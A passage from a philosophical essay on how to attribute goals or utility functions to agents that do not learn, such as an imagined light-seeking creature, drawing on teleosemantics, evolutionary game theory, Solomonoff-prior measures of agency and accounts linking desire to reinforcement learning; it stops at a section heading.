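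For the frog, Neander's and Millikan's answers may be compatible. Neander's answer specifies which inputs set off the snap, which is part of describing the frog's policy. Millikan's answer is closer to what we need to identify the frog's goal, because a utility function ranks outcomes. We could say that the frog snaps at dark specks to get food. A similar account is harder to give for the kimu, because Pietroski stipulates that they enjoy seeing red, so they seem to have a goal of their own that differs from the benefit that selection favoured.

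Some philosophers, including Dennett, think it doesn't matter if the frog's signal has no single meaning. David Papineau thinks that meanings are indeterminate in any animal without separate beliefs and desires. Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, accepts that it is often unclear what selection has favoured but argues that the unclarity stays within fairly narrow limits. For example, it might be unclear whether the frog's goal is food or dark specks, but it clearly isn't shade.

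Fodor later turned to properties that always go together, such as having three sides and having three angles. This version of the problem does not matter for utility functions, because if two descriptions apply to exactly the same possible outcomes, replacing one with the other leaves the utility function unchanged.

### From food to offspring

Catching a fly gives the frog a meal, which helps it to survive and so to reproduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a longer example, in which a mutation changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in its blood. The antelope takes up more oxygen, so it can live on higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer. It becomes healthier and has more offspring. All these effects helped the mutation to spread. If food is the frog's goal because it explains why snapping spread, having offspring seems at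 least as good a candidate for the goal.

By contrast, MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness tends to favour earlier states over the later ones they lead to. It therefore favours catching the fly over having offspring as the goal, but it doesn't single out food either.

Some scholars think that utility and fitness are closely connected. Cooper, quoted in Schulz's *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility* (2014), called the two "almost the same thing" and held that expected utilities work like an organism's internal estimates of its fitness. This view is attractive partly because it lets biology and economics share results. For example, biologists have found that the variability of a strategy's results affects its fitness, and some scholars infer that economists should expect people to avoid risk.

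Others point out that people may want sex without wanting babies, even if the babies are what mattered for fitness. Tooby and Cosmides's point that animals only execute adaptations is also an argument against equating an agent's goal with fitness.

Schulz accepts that fitness and utility often rank options in the same order. An animal that prefers what is biologically good for it tends to have more offspring, which may inherit its preferences. But he argues that fitness and utility behave differently when the values of the options change.

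One of his examples is the prairie dog, which may have to cope with large swings in temperature. Prairie dogs could evolve a tolerance for them, or they could dig tunnels where the temperature is steadier. Digging the tunnels is a case of niche construction, in which organisms change their own selective environment. Write w for the fitness of a trait in the open and w′ for its fitness once there are tunnels, after subtracting the cost of digging. Tunnelling spreads if

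w′(best trait with tunnels) > w(best trait in the open)

If the best animals average 2.4 surviving offspring with tunnels and 2.1 in the open, tunnelling spreads.

People can do something similar with their preferences. A woman who wants a new car could come to prefer keeping her old car and her savings. Philosophers call preferences that change to fit the circumstances adaptive preferences. To find out whether the change raises her utility, we would have to check whether

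u′(keeping the old car) > u(buying a new one)

where u is her utility function before the change and u′ is her utility function after it. Standard economic theory gives this comparison no meaning, because we can rescale each function separately. Suppose that buying a new car has a utility of 60 under u, and keeping the old one has a utility of 100 under u′. If we divide every value of u′ by ten, the second figure becomes 10 and the inequality no longer holds, although her preferences are the same. We can't do this with fitness, because it always measures expected reproductive success.

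We could add a rule for comparing the two functions, such as assigning 0 to the worst option and 1 to the best in each. Schulz thinks such rules are reasonable only in some cases, because utilities can represent anything from expected pleasure to moral commitments.

He also notes that selection works through small improvements, so it can get stuck at a trait that is better than similar traits but not the best available. Economic theory assumes that an agent picks the best option overall. He concludes that the two processes lead to the same outcome only if fitness and utility rank the options alike, the local optimum is also the global one, and either there is only one function of each kind or utilities are comparable across functions.

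This argument against equating fitness with utility is weaker for agents that don't learn. A frog whose policy never changes gives us no earlier and later preferences to compare, so a single utility function may be enough. Tooby and Cosmides's objection is stronger here because it doesn't depend on preferences changing.

Niche construction causes a further problem for the evolutionary view. Once prairie dogs live in tunnels, selection acts on their other traits in an environment that their own behaviour has created. So we can't first describe the selective environment and then infer the animals' goals from it, because the environment depends partly on the policy we are trying to interpret.

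### Agents without ancestors

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, Swampman, goes home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson thought its words would mean nothing because it had never encountered the things they were about. *On Swampkinds* (Millikan, 1996) quotes this passage alongside Millikan's own earlier example of an accidental double, which she had said would have no beliefs, hopes or fears because it had no evolutionary history.

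On the evolutionary view, a frog formed by accident would likewise have no goal, although it would catch as many flies as its ordinary double. Many people find such conclusions very hard to accept, particularly about Swampman.

One reply is that we should distrust our intuitions about things that merely look designed. Fred Dretske imagines that a storm in a junkyard assembles a replica of his car, except that the needle of its fuel gauge doesn't respond to the fuel in the tank. He argues that the gauge isn't failing to do anything, even though we might call it broken, because nobody designed it to measure fuel.

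This reply is convincing about the gauge but less so about Swampman, who might be conscious. If Swampman has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that he is seeing something red, and that looks like a mental state with content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Dretske would deny that Swampman is conscious. The reply works better for a non-learning agent that has no experiences.

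Millikan also argues that we can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, because frogs share ancestors and selection has kept them similar. What we know about people in general applies to Swampman only because he happens to match Davidson. Since he belongs to no species, his organs can work properly or improperly only in relation to somebody's interests. She adds that if his brain made good soup for cannibals, making soup would be as much its function as thinking.

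Many defenders of these theories also say that imaginary cases are irrelevant. They compare their claim to the discovery that water is H₂O, which we still accept even though we can imagine a different liquid that looks the same. Papineau admits, however, that real Swampmen would be evidence against the theory.

Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, replies that real creatures must have been in a similar position. At some point in evolution, an animal had the first internal state that could later count as a representation. Suppose a random mutation gave her a state that responded to something in her surroundings and led her to act in a way that helped her survive. Her offspring inherited the state and behaved in the same way. On the historical theory, the state represents something in the offspring, because there it has a short history of selection,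 but it represents nothing in the mother.

This example isn't as extreme as Swampman, because the mother has ancestors and the rest of her body has a history. A defender of the evolutionary view could also say that selection can't favour anything in one generation, and that a goal emerges gradually over many. Even so, the mother would be a real animal that behaved just like her distant descendants but lacked a goal that they had. This consequence counts against the view, though Millikan seems willing to accept it.

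A more conciliatory reply is to give Swampman a substitute for content. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* argues that the structure of his brain fits Davidson's house as well as Davidson's own brain did, so we can explain how he finds the door by saying that his brain contains a model of the house. But his model isn't supposed to fit anything, and only convenience gives us a reason to call it an accurate model of our world rather than a very inaccurate model of some bizarre world. For agents without a history, this reply amounts to using the present environment for convenience.

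We could also drop the requirement of a selection history. Dong and Piccinini (2024), in *Rethinking Functions*, define a trait's function as its regular contribution to an organism's biological goals, such as survival and reproduction. An accidental frog's tongue could then have the function of catching food. But this definition starts from a list of goals, so it doesn't help us discover what the frog's goals are. In a reply, the Brains Blog's *Selection is Inescapable* defines functions by what a trait would contribute in a fully functional system in its natural environment. It argues that selection is still fundamental to determining context. An accidental frog might be able to live in many environments, none of which would be its natural one.

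### What a narrow environment selects for

So far, we have asked which goal to attribute to a policy that selection has already produced. The range of environments also affects what kind of policy evolves. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* (DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, 2022) studies when evolution favours agents that maximise a utility function and when it favours agents that always do the same thing.

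In their main example, two players each choose a number. If one chooses a and the other chooses b, the first player's payoff is

a × (κb + 1 − a)

Payoffs count as fitness. When one player chooses a higher number, the other's payoff rises if κ is positive and falls if κ is negative. Some players maximise their own payoff plus α times the other player's. A positive α makes them altruistic and a negative α makes them spiteful. The players know each other's α.

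Earlier work showed that when every player is a utility maximiser of this kind, the only evolutionarily stable value of α is κ/(2 − κ). The table gives the results for two values of κ.

| κ | Choice and payoff if both are selfish | Stable α | Choice and payoff with the stable α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667, 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.750, 0.469 |
| −0.5 | 0.400, 0.160 | −0.200 | 0.417, 0.156 |

When κ is positive, altruism benefits the altruist because the other player expects a high number and responds with a higher number of their own. When κ is negative, spite benefits the spiteful player because the other player responds with a lower number. If both players are spiteful, they end up slightly worse off than two selfish ones.

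DiGiovanni and colleagues then add players who always choose the same number, whoever they face. They also subtract a small penalty from utility maximisers' payoffs for working out the best response. However small the penalty, the only stable strategy in a single game is always to choose the number that two selfish players would choose. A population of utility maximisers with the same α isn't stable, because they all end up choosing the same number, and a mutant who always chooses that number gets the same payoff without the penalty. When κ is 0.5, the stable strategy is always to choose 0.667.

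The result can change when players face several games. DiGiovanni and colleagues then also penalise a fixed strategy for each separate number it uses, but apply this penalty to a utility maximiser only once, for its α. Suppose this penalty is 0.0015 and the penalty for working out best responses is 0.00001. A fixed strategy with a different number for each of two games has a total penalty of 0.003, compared with 0.00151 for a utility maximiser. A fixed strategy that uses one number for both games has a penalty of only 0.0015, but that number may suit neither game well.

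The simulations used populations of ten players and two games, one with κ = 0.5 and the other with κ = −0.5. With a charge of 0.0015, utility maximisers took over at every tested mixture of the two games. With lower charges, the populations often switched back and forth between selfish utility maximisers and fixed strategies.

In other simulations, fixed strategies won when the two games were nearly the same, with κ at −0.01 in one and 0.001 in the other. They also won when one game made up only 0.005% of play. A population that plays two games can therefore evolve as if it played only one.

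The simulations show that utility maximisers can win, but not how often this happens in nature. DiGiovanni and colleagues set the penalty for each number at roughly the lowest level that made utility maximisers win almost every time. This was at least a hundred times the penalty for working out best responses, and they admit that it might look unrealistically large. They defend it by arguing that learning a separate response for each situation, and recognising when to use it, is a recurring burden. The players also need to know each other's preferences. The simulated players switch to better strategies during the simulation, which resembles learning within a lifetime more than genetic inheritance.

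Even with these limits, the model gives a reason to be cautious about policies shaped by one narrow environment. A player who always chooses 0.667 has no utility function inside it, and its behaviour fits many goals, including the trivial goal of choosing 0.667. From its history, we can learn which game it evolved in and that the choice was good for fitness there. If we moved it to a game with another κ, we couldn't infer from its policy what it wanted there. A utility maximiser uses the same α in every game, so we can use its α to attribute a definite goal to it in the new game. Neither player has to learn, since each can follow a fixed rule.

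DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that their model might also apply to reinforcement learning, where developers often penalise complicated policies. Agents trained together on tasks that fit the model's assumptions might therefore develop altruistic or spiteful preferences. By the same reasoning, training on one task, or many nearly identical ones, would favour a simple fixed response.

Even a wide range of environments might not settle what an agent's goal is. If a frog's ancestors lived in a thousand different ponds, but every dark speck in every pond was a fly, we would still face Fodor's problem of whether the frog's goal is to catch flies or dark specks.

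## The view that all possible environments count

We could judge a frog's policy in every environment that a computer program could simulate, rather than only in the ponds where its ancestors lived. We would include ponds where all the dark specks are pellets, and give more weight to environments with simpler descriptions. We would then not have to decide which environment the frog belongs in.

This proposal avoids several problems with the alternatives. Two identical thermostats always have the same utility function, whoever or whatever made them. The two-bitser keeps its goal when somebody ships it to Panama, and a frog formed by accident has the same goal as its ordinary double.

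### Weighting environments by simplicity

The proposal needs weights of some kind. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy would count as good if we required only that no other policy do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. For any policy and any rival, some environment gives the policy full reward and the rival none from the first moment they act differently onward. The weights also cannot be equal, because there are infinitely many environments.

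The usual solution is to weight each environment by its description length, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. A trillion zeros in a row have a short description, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list of results. The Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, gives an environment μ the weight

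2^−K(μ)

where K(μ) is its description length. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 13-bit description counts for an eighth as much as one with a 10-bit description.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defend the preference for simplicity with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people expect 10 to come next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the first four numbers equally well and gives 58, but hardly anyone would bet on it. Legg and Hutter use the prior to score how intelligent a policy π is:

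Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in environment μ. Russell and Subramanian's average for a designer has the same form, with the designer's probabilities in place of the simplicity weights. In Legg and Hutter's score, the rewards come from the environments, so the goal is already specified. To attribute a utility function to the agent, we would again have to infer it from the policy.

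Legg and Hutter's score counts all environments, but *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that those with descriptions of 100 bits or fewer almost completely determine it, even though almost all environments have longer descriptions. A moonlit field with realistic grass, optics and predators would surely take far more than 100 bits to describe. The proposal therefore favours toy worlds over any environment a real animal has lived in, although it was supposed to favour none.

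A wide mixture of environments also puts agents that don't learn at a disadvantage, because the best policy for such a mixture usually does learn. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one, which is right half the time. Suppose that in half of all games, each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten. In those games, guessing one is right 18% of the time and guessing two 81%. In the long run, a player who noticed the bias and switched to two would win about 66% of rounds across all games, compared with 34% for a player who always guessed one. With fair coins, we could explain the fixed player's behaviour by saying that it wants to win. Over both kinds of game, this explanation fits the behaviour much less well, while "it wants to say one" fits just as well as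 before.

### Kosoy's measure

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy uses the Solomonoff prior to measure how far a policy behaves like an agent with a goal. The obvious test is whether the policy is the best one for some utility function and some prior over environments, but every deterministic policy passes it, if only with a trivial utility function or a prior contrived to punish all other actions. Kosoy's solution is to charge for complicated utility functions and priors. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) gives the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

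g(π) = max over U and M of [K(π′) − K(U, M)]

Here U is a utility function and M is a programming language, or more exactly a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each language has its own Solomonoff prior, because the length of a program depends on the language. π′ is the policy with the shortest description among those that do at least as well as π at maximising U, on average over the prior for M. K(U, M) is the number of bits needed to describe U and M together.

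Suppose a policy takes 10,000 bits to describe. The table shows how three candidate utility functions might do when descriptions are written in an ordinary programming language.

| Utility function | Shortest policy that does as well | Utility function and language | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fairly simple goal | 8,000 | 500 | 7,500 |
| Reward for exactly this policy's actions | 10,000 | about 10,000 | about 0 |
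| The same value for everything | almost 0 | almost 0 | about 0 |

The trivial utility function gains nothing, because describing it takes as many bits as describing the policy. A computable policy can't score much more than its own description length, so Kosoy suggests thinking of the score as how many of the policy's bits contribute to its agency. "Move towards light" might take a few dozen bits to describe, so the light-seeking creature could score a few dozen at most.

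If a policy scores highly, the natural candidates for its goal are the utility functions that come closest to the maximum. Kosoy doesn't expect this to give a stable answer for every object, writing that "there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock". The method might work better for very agentic policies. Kosoy conjectured that if a perfect agent is optimal for two computable utility functions, then around any given history the two differ only in scale and starting point. Kosoy has since added that the conjecture is false as stated, though another version might be true.

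### The telos margin

The forum post *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* compares two ways of describing the same agent. The "behaviour form" is a program that turns the agent's inputs and memory into actions, and its shortest length is the behaviour complexity. The "utility form" is the shortest program for a utility function that the agent's behaviour already maximises, given the expectations that the Solomonoff prior supports after each history. Because a trivial utility function is always available, the utility complexity never exceeds the behaviour complexity by more than a constant, C, the cost of the conversion. The agent's telos (Greek for "purpose") is

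telos = (behaviour complexity + C) − utility complexity

A utility function that always returns 0 would be a problem for this definition, because it is very short and every behaviour maximises it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* traces the same problem to a classical result about inferring rewards, which is that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. The telos margin addresses it by adding a "specification complexity", the average number of bits needed to pick out the agent's behaviour from the others that maximise the same function.

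Suppose an agent's behaviour takes 1,000 bits to specify and C is 20. The constant function might take only 5 bits, but it rules out no behaviour, so specifying the agent's behaviour still takes nearly 1,000 more. The telos is therefore only about 1,020 − 1,005 = 15. If a 100-bit goal narrowed the possibilities enough that 50 more bits specified the behaviour, the telos would be 1,020 − 150 = 870. Oesterheld's formula has a similar safeguard against goals that almost anything would serve.

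The post's example of an agent with high telos is an imaginary AI that makes as many paperclips as possible. It can respond to any obstacle, so describing its behaviour takes a huge program, but its utility function needs little more than a way to recognise paperclips. A pocket calculator has very low telos, because its only plausible goal is to display the right answer, and stating that goal takes as long as describing what it does. Humans come somewhere in between. The post suggests that calling humans adaptation-executers means that even the simplest utility function for a human is not much simpler than a list of our adaptations.

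A commenter objected that some agents have no utility function. An agent that always goes from state A to B, B to C, and C back to A seems to prefer each state to the one before, and no assignment of numbers to the three states can represent those preferences. The post's author replied that a utility function over whole histories could reward continuing the cycle. The reply is correct, but that function would be little more than a copy of the agent's rule, so the agent would have hardly any telos.

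### Short programs that take forever

Kosoy's measure and the telos margin both count the length of a program and ignore its running time, which gives odd results for some extremely purposeful agents. A program that simulates every plan and picks the one that yields the most paperclips could be quite short, although it might need longer than the age of the universe to choose its first action. Its behaviour complexity and its telos would both be low.

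A similar problem arises with AlphaGo's network, which Orseau and colleagues considered a good candidate for having goals. The shortest program that plays Go at least as well as the network probably searches every possible game to the end. Kosoy's formula would then give the network a score near zero for having the goal of winning at Go.

The telos margin also requires the agent to be exactly optimal. Leike and Hutter note that no computable policy collects as much reward as possible across all computable environments. Any paperclip maker we could build would sometimes make mistakes, so a function that simply counts paperclips would not qualify as its utility form. Kosoy's measure avoids this problem because it measures only how hard it is to do as well as the agent does.

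Orseau and colleagues ran into the problem of running time when they considered using the Solomonoff prior in their method. A single short program can turn any goal into actions, so describing a system as a device never takes many more bits than describing it as an agent. They suggest a "speed prior", which also penalises slow programs. This would penalise devices for their computing time but not agents for their planning, and everything might then look like an agent, so they propose doubling the penalty for each bit of the utility function. Kosoy also expects to replace the Solomonoff prior, preferably with one made up of environments in which an agent could feasibly work out what to do.

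### Measures that assume one environment

No program can compute description lengths in general, so researchers who want to measure real systems have mostly gone back to using a single environment. In one experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, an agent on a windy 4-by-10 grid had to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. They enlarged the region from one square along each edge to four and worked out the best policy for each size. The score for wanting to reach the region fell as the region grew, because it became easier to reach. When they allowed any utility function over positions, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so seemed to want only those. Starting the agent in other places might have revealed the broader goal, which is a good reason to use more than one environment.

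*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) assumes a particular task and a way of scoring it. It divides the agent's improvement over random actions by the improvement the agent could have made with full use of its capabilities. If random actions score 2, full use of the agent's capabilities would score 10 and the agent scores 6, its goal-directedness is 0.5. A weak agent that does its best can therefore have a goal-directedness of 1. This measures how hard an agent tries at a goal we have already chosen, so we can't use it to find out which goal the light-seeking creature has.

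The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) measures how close a policy comes to the best one for achieving a given result from a given state. It also calculates the state's "agency", which is the difference between the best and worst policies' probabilities of success. If the best policy succeeds 90% of the time and the worst 88%, the agency is only 0.02, and even following the best policy provides little evidence of intention. A state's agency depends on the environment, so the same action can be strong evidence of intention in one environment and almost none in another.

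Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure is objective. They object that MacDermott and colleagues' framework models a single agent in an environment that doesn't respond to it strategically. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on the other's policy, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They also ask how to distinguish closely related goals, such as winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin. They conclude that a score for goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

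The Solomonoff prior addresses part of this criticism, at least in theory. A rival mouse is another program, so the set of all computable environments includes environments with rival mice, and a penalty for description length gives some reason to prefer "win" to "win by two sets". But the prior doesn't make the calculations easier.

Observers might also learn an agent's goal by designing the environments themselves. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that this can work in principle, but only under strong assumptions. The observer must see everything relevant, and the agent must pursue its goal optimally and carry it over perfectly to each new environment. The light-seeking creature doesn't adapt to new environments at all, so even an observer who had tested it in every environment would still need to decide how much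 weight to give each test.

### The light-seeking creature in a mixture

Suppose the chooser in the earlier example doesn't know whether the creature will live in the moonlit field or the lamp room, considers them equally likely, and must pick either a light-seeker or a dark-seeker. If the goal is open sky, the light-seeker reaches it only in the field and the dark-seeker only in the lamp room, so the chooser picks the light-seeker with probability 0.5. If the goal is nearness to light, the light-seeker does better in both places. If the goal is touching a hot surface, the light-seeker does better in the lamp room and no worse in the field. The chooser therefore picks the light-seeker with probability 0.9 for each of these two goals.

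| Goal | Prior | P(a\|u), mixture | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sky | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.31 |
| Nearness to light | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.56 |
| Touching a hot surface | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.13 |

Open sky did as well as nearness to light in the field alone, but now does much worse. The difference is even starker on MacDermott and colleagues' measure if the creature can't tell the two places apart. Light and heat then each score 0.69, but sky scores 0 because both directions lead to it equally often.

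Philosophers call goals about things close to the senses, such as a bright patch, "proximal", and goals about things further along the causal chain, such as open sky, "distal". The example suggests that wider sets of environments favour proximal goals, but this depends on the weights. If the field had a weight of 60%, the light-seeker would be the better choice for all three goals, and the posteriors would equal the priors. Distal goals lose probability only if the link between light and sky is unreliable across the whole set. With a simplicity prior it probably would be, since "the light side leads to the sky" and "the dark side leads to the sky" take about the same number of bits to describe.

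Nearness to light could also lose its advantage if the set of environments included worlds where a lens makes dark things register as bright, like the lens in the blue-minimising robot example. In those worlds, the creature moves away from light. The only goal that fits its behaviour in every world is to move towards whatever registers as light, which is almost a copy of the creature's rule.

Kosoy's utility functions and those of the telos margin make this worse because they assign values to histories of inputs and actions. Such a function can reward the input that usually comes from open sky, but it can't refer to the sky itself. Kosoy has a separate research direction on utility functions over hidden states of the world, but these require somebody to choose an ontology, which is a list of the kinds of states there are.

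More versatile policies can keep their distal goals in a wide set of environments. For example, a creature might move towards light until it feels heat, then turn round and keep going towards the dark. It follows a fixed rule with a little memory, so it doesn't learn, but it reaches the sky in both the field and the lamp room. The chooser now picks between this creature and the original light-seeker, again without knowing where the creature will live. A chooser who wants sky picks the new creature with probability 0.9, and a chooser with either of the other goals picks it with probability 0.1. If the new creature is picked, the posteriors are 0.88 for sky, 0.10 for light and 0.02 for heat. Judging policies in many environments therefore favours proximal goals mainly for policies that can't correct for differences between environments.

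### The choice of programming language

Every description length depends on a programming language, and a language with a built-in word for "sky" gives goals about the sky shorter descriptions. In the mixture, the odds of open sky against nearness to light are 5 to 9. If a language described open sky in one bit less and was otherwise the same, those odds would double to 10 to 9, and open sky would become the creature's most probable goal.

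The standard defence is the invariance theorem. A program in one language will run in another if we put a translator in front of it, so switching languages adds at most the translator's length to any description. Legg and Hutter say that this length is small for reasonable languages. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a translator of 1,000 bits could change the weight by a factor of 2^1000, about 10^301.

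Orseau and colleagues reply that the effect of the prior "quickly vanishes with evidence". If some computable rule describes a system's behaviour, the Solomonoff mixture soon predicts that behaviour almost as well as the rule does. The rule's description length limits the mixture's total extra prediction error, however long we watch. This is a good reply when we want to know what the system will do next. But we already know everything the light-seeking creature will do, and we still don't know its goal. The chooser is at most nine times as likely to pick its policy for one goal as for another, so the whole policy provides only about three bits of evidence. A difference of four bits between languages could outweigh that. A more complicated policy, picked from a much larger range of alternatives, could provide thousands of bits.

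The invariance theorem has no equivalent for choosing actions, as Leike and Hutter show with a "dogmatic prior". They take any computable policy and construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows it, but gives no reward after the first departure. They then choose a language in which this environment has a very short description. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the environment has 99% of the weight. Any departure from the policy then has an expected reward of less than 0.01, so the agent does best to follow the policy as long as its expected reward is higher than that. Even doing nothing can be almost the most intelligent policy in a suitable language.

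More evidence doesn't weaken a dogmatic prior, because the predicted punishment would follow only actions that the agent never takes. An agent that explored might discover that no punishment follows, but the light-seeking creature never moves towards the dark. If we give the creature a dogmatic prior, we could say that it wants open sky even in the lamp room, and that it is right to avoid the dark because, according to its prior, something terrible would happen there.

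Kosoy's formula is a partial remedy because it searches over languages and penalizes the description length of the one it uses. Leike and Hutter's construction lengthens the language's description by roughly the description length of the policy. For a policy of 10,000 bits, the penalty cancels out whatever the construction gains. For a policy of 30 bits, the penalty is small, but such a policy can't score much above 30 anyway, so Kosoy's measure attributes hardly any goal to it. Changing the language used to measure these lengths changes the score only by a constant, which is negligible for a score in the thousands but could be larger than the light-seeking creature's whole score.

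Nobody has found a natural choice of programming language. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who looked for a stable set of probabilities over universal machines based on how easily each can simulate the others, but no such set exists. We could require a language with a short translator to and from some standard one, but then we would have to choose the standard.

An observer can get evidence that is unavailable to the creature. For example, someone could release a dark-seeker in the lamp room and watch it reach the sky unharmed, which would refute the dogmatic prior. But such experiments provide information about the actual lamp room, so the more of them we take into account, the more weight we give to the creature's real surroundings and the closer we come to judging it by its present environment.

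## The view that only learners, or agents that represent goals, have preferences

The light-seeking creature may have no goal, although all these proposals assume that it has one and that we only need the right environment to find it. *The emergence of systematicity in minimally cognitive agents* (2013) points out that we tend to attribute less agency to an animal when its behaviour is obviously automatic or repetitive, as when a honeybee keeps bouncing against a window pane. If a creature would do the same thing regardless of the outcome, it may be a mistake to ask what it was trying to achieve.

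Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that agency or desire requires learning. Others look for something inside the agent that ranks outcomes or actions. The light-seeking creature, as described so far, does not learn, and nothing inside it ranks outcomes or actions.

### What a state means to a learner

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske tried to show how beliefs could help explain what a body does even though nerves and muscles already seem to explain every movement. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, describes his answer, which distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. When a thermostat turns on the heater, the triggering cause is the temperature falling below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The structuring cause is the work of the person who connected the thermostat to the heater and not to the washing machine, and it explains why a fall in temperature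 has this effect.

Dretske thinks that reasons are structuring causes. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at some, finds them palatable, and forms a connection between that state and pecking. The connection forms partly because the state correlates with red pellets. From then on, Dretske holds, the state represents red pellets, and what it represents helps to explain why this bird pecks. He treats desire similarly. As Ludwig explains, a pure desire for a stimulus, such as a pleasant taste, is the tendency to form such connections when behaviour produces that stimulus.

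A male hoverfly acts on instinct. He has an internal state that sometimes occurs when a female passes, and that state makes him turn. This correlation helped earlier flies with the same wiring to leave descendants, so it explains why there are hoverflies like him. By Dretske's reasoning, it doesn't explain why this particular fly has the wiring, because he inherited it and would have it even if every moving spot he had ever seen had been a pebble. Similarly, if a choir admits only people who can read music, its rule explains why everyone in the choir can read music, but not why any one singer can. On this view, the meaning of an internal state helps to explain a learner's individual behaviour, but in an instinctive creature it explains only why the species is built as it is.

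One could reply that selection also helps to explain why an individual fly has the rule it does. A rule as elaborate as the hoverfly's presumably evolved in many small steps, and each step became likely only because selection had already spread the one before. Without that history, this fly would almost certainly have had a different rule.

Dennett asked why it should matter whether learning, evolution or design connected the state to the behaviour. The quick answer is that without the learning requirement, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this unsatisfying. He suggests that agents may also need some independence from the information that went into their original design, but admits that a full defence of the learning requirement would need more than this.

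Ludwig objects that when we ask for people's reasons, we aren't asking about their distant past. If we were convinced that someone had existed for only five minutes, we could still explain why he opened a window by saying that he wanted fresh air. Ludwig also argues that Dretske's account gets the order of events wrong. The bird's state acquires its meaning only once it already causes pecking, so what made it cause pecking was its earlier correlation with red pellets, not its meaning.

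If Ludwig is right about the order of events, the contrast between learning and instinct is much weaker than Dretske thought. In both the bird and the hoverfly, an earlier correlation explains the present wiring. The only difference is that the correlation occurred during the bird's own life but during the lives of the hoverfly's ancestors.

### Learning what actions lead to

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network that labels images, learned to answer "panda" when it was in an internal state that correlated with pictures of pandas. It meets Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything. During its training, every picture came with the correct answer, and the network's answers had no effect on which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, the system receives rewards instead of correct answers, and its actions affect the situations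 it meets later. To do well, it has to learn to take actions that bring rewards only several steps later.

A common method, Q-learning, shows how this works. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

R + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action there according to its estimates, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

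Suppose a robot can go from a hall to a kitchen and plug itself into a charger, which brings a reward of 10 and ends the run. All its estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the robot changes each estimate by half the error. The first time it plugs itself in, the error is 10, so its estimate for plugging in rises to 5. The next time it goes from the hall to the kitchen, it gets no reward for the move, but the error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so its estimate for going to the kitchen rises to 2.25. The robot now favours going to the kitchen because it can plug itself in there.

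Butlin holds that a system is an agent with goals only if its outputs result from learning that is sensitive to consequences in this way. A robot programmed to get through one particular maze isn't an agent, and neither is a planner that relies on a model its programmer supplied. A language model trained only to predict the next word isn't one either, because during training its predictions don't affect what it reads next.

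This account also distinguishes goals from functions such as the heart's. Butlin attributes goals only to whole systems that use information about the outcomes of their earlier actions to change how they act.

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder argues that reward is essential to desire, and that motivation and pleasure, which we also associate with it, are not. On his account, roughly, to want something for its own sake is to represent it in a way that contributes to the signal that drives reward-based learning. A creature without such a learning system would therefore want nothing, however purposefully it moved. A completely paralysed person could still want it to rain. *Reinforcement learning* (2022), a guide for philosophers of mind, also uses principles from the field to characterise desire.

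However, what counts as a reward may be fixed. A rat might learn to press a lever for water containing an artificial sweetener. As Spurrett (2018) points out in *The Descent of Preferences*, such sweeteners trigger receptors whose function is to respond to digestible sugars. Even though the rat has learned that the lever leads to a sweet taste, we can still ask whether it wants sweetness or sugar, just as we can ask whether the frog wants dark specks or food. If the rat's reward system never changes, its learning can't settle the question, because the rat learns to get whatever triggers that system.

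### Systems that would adapt

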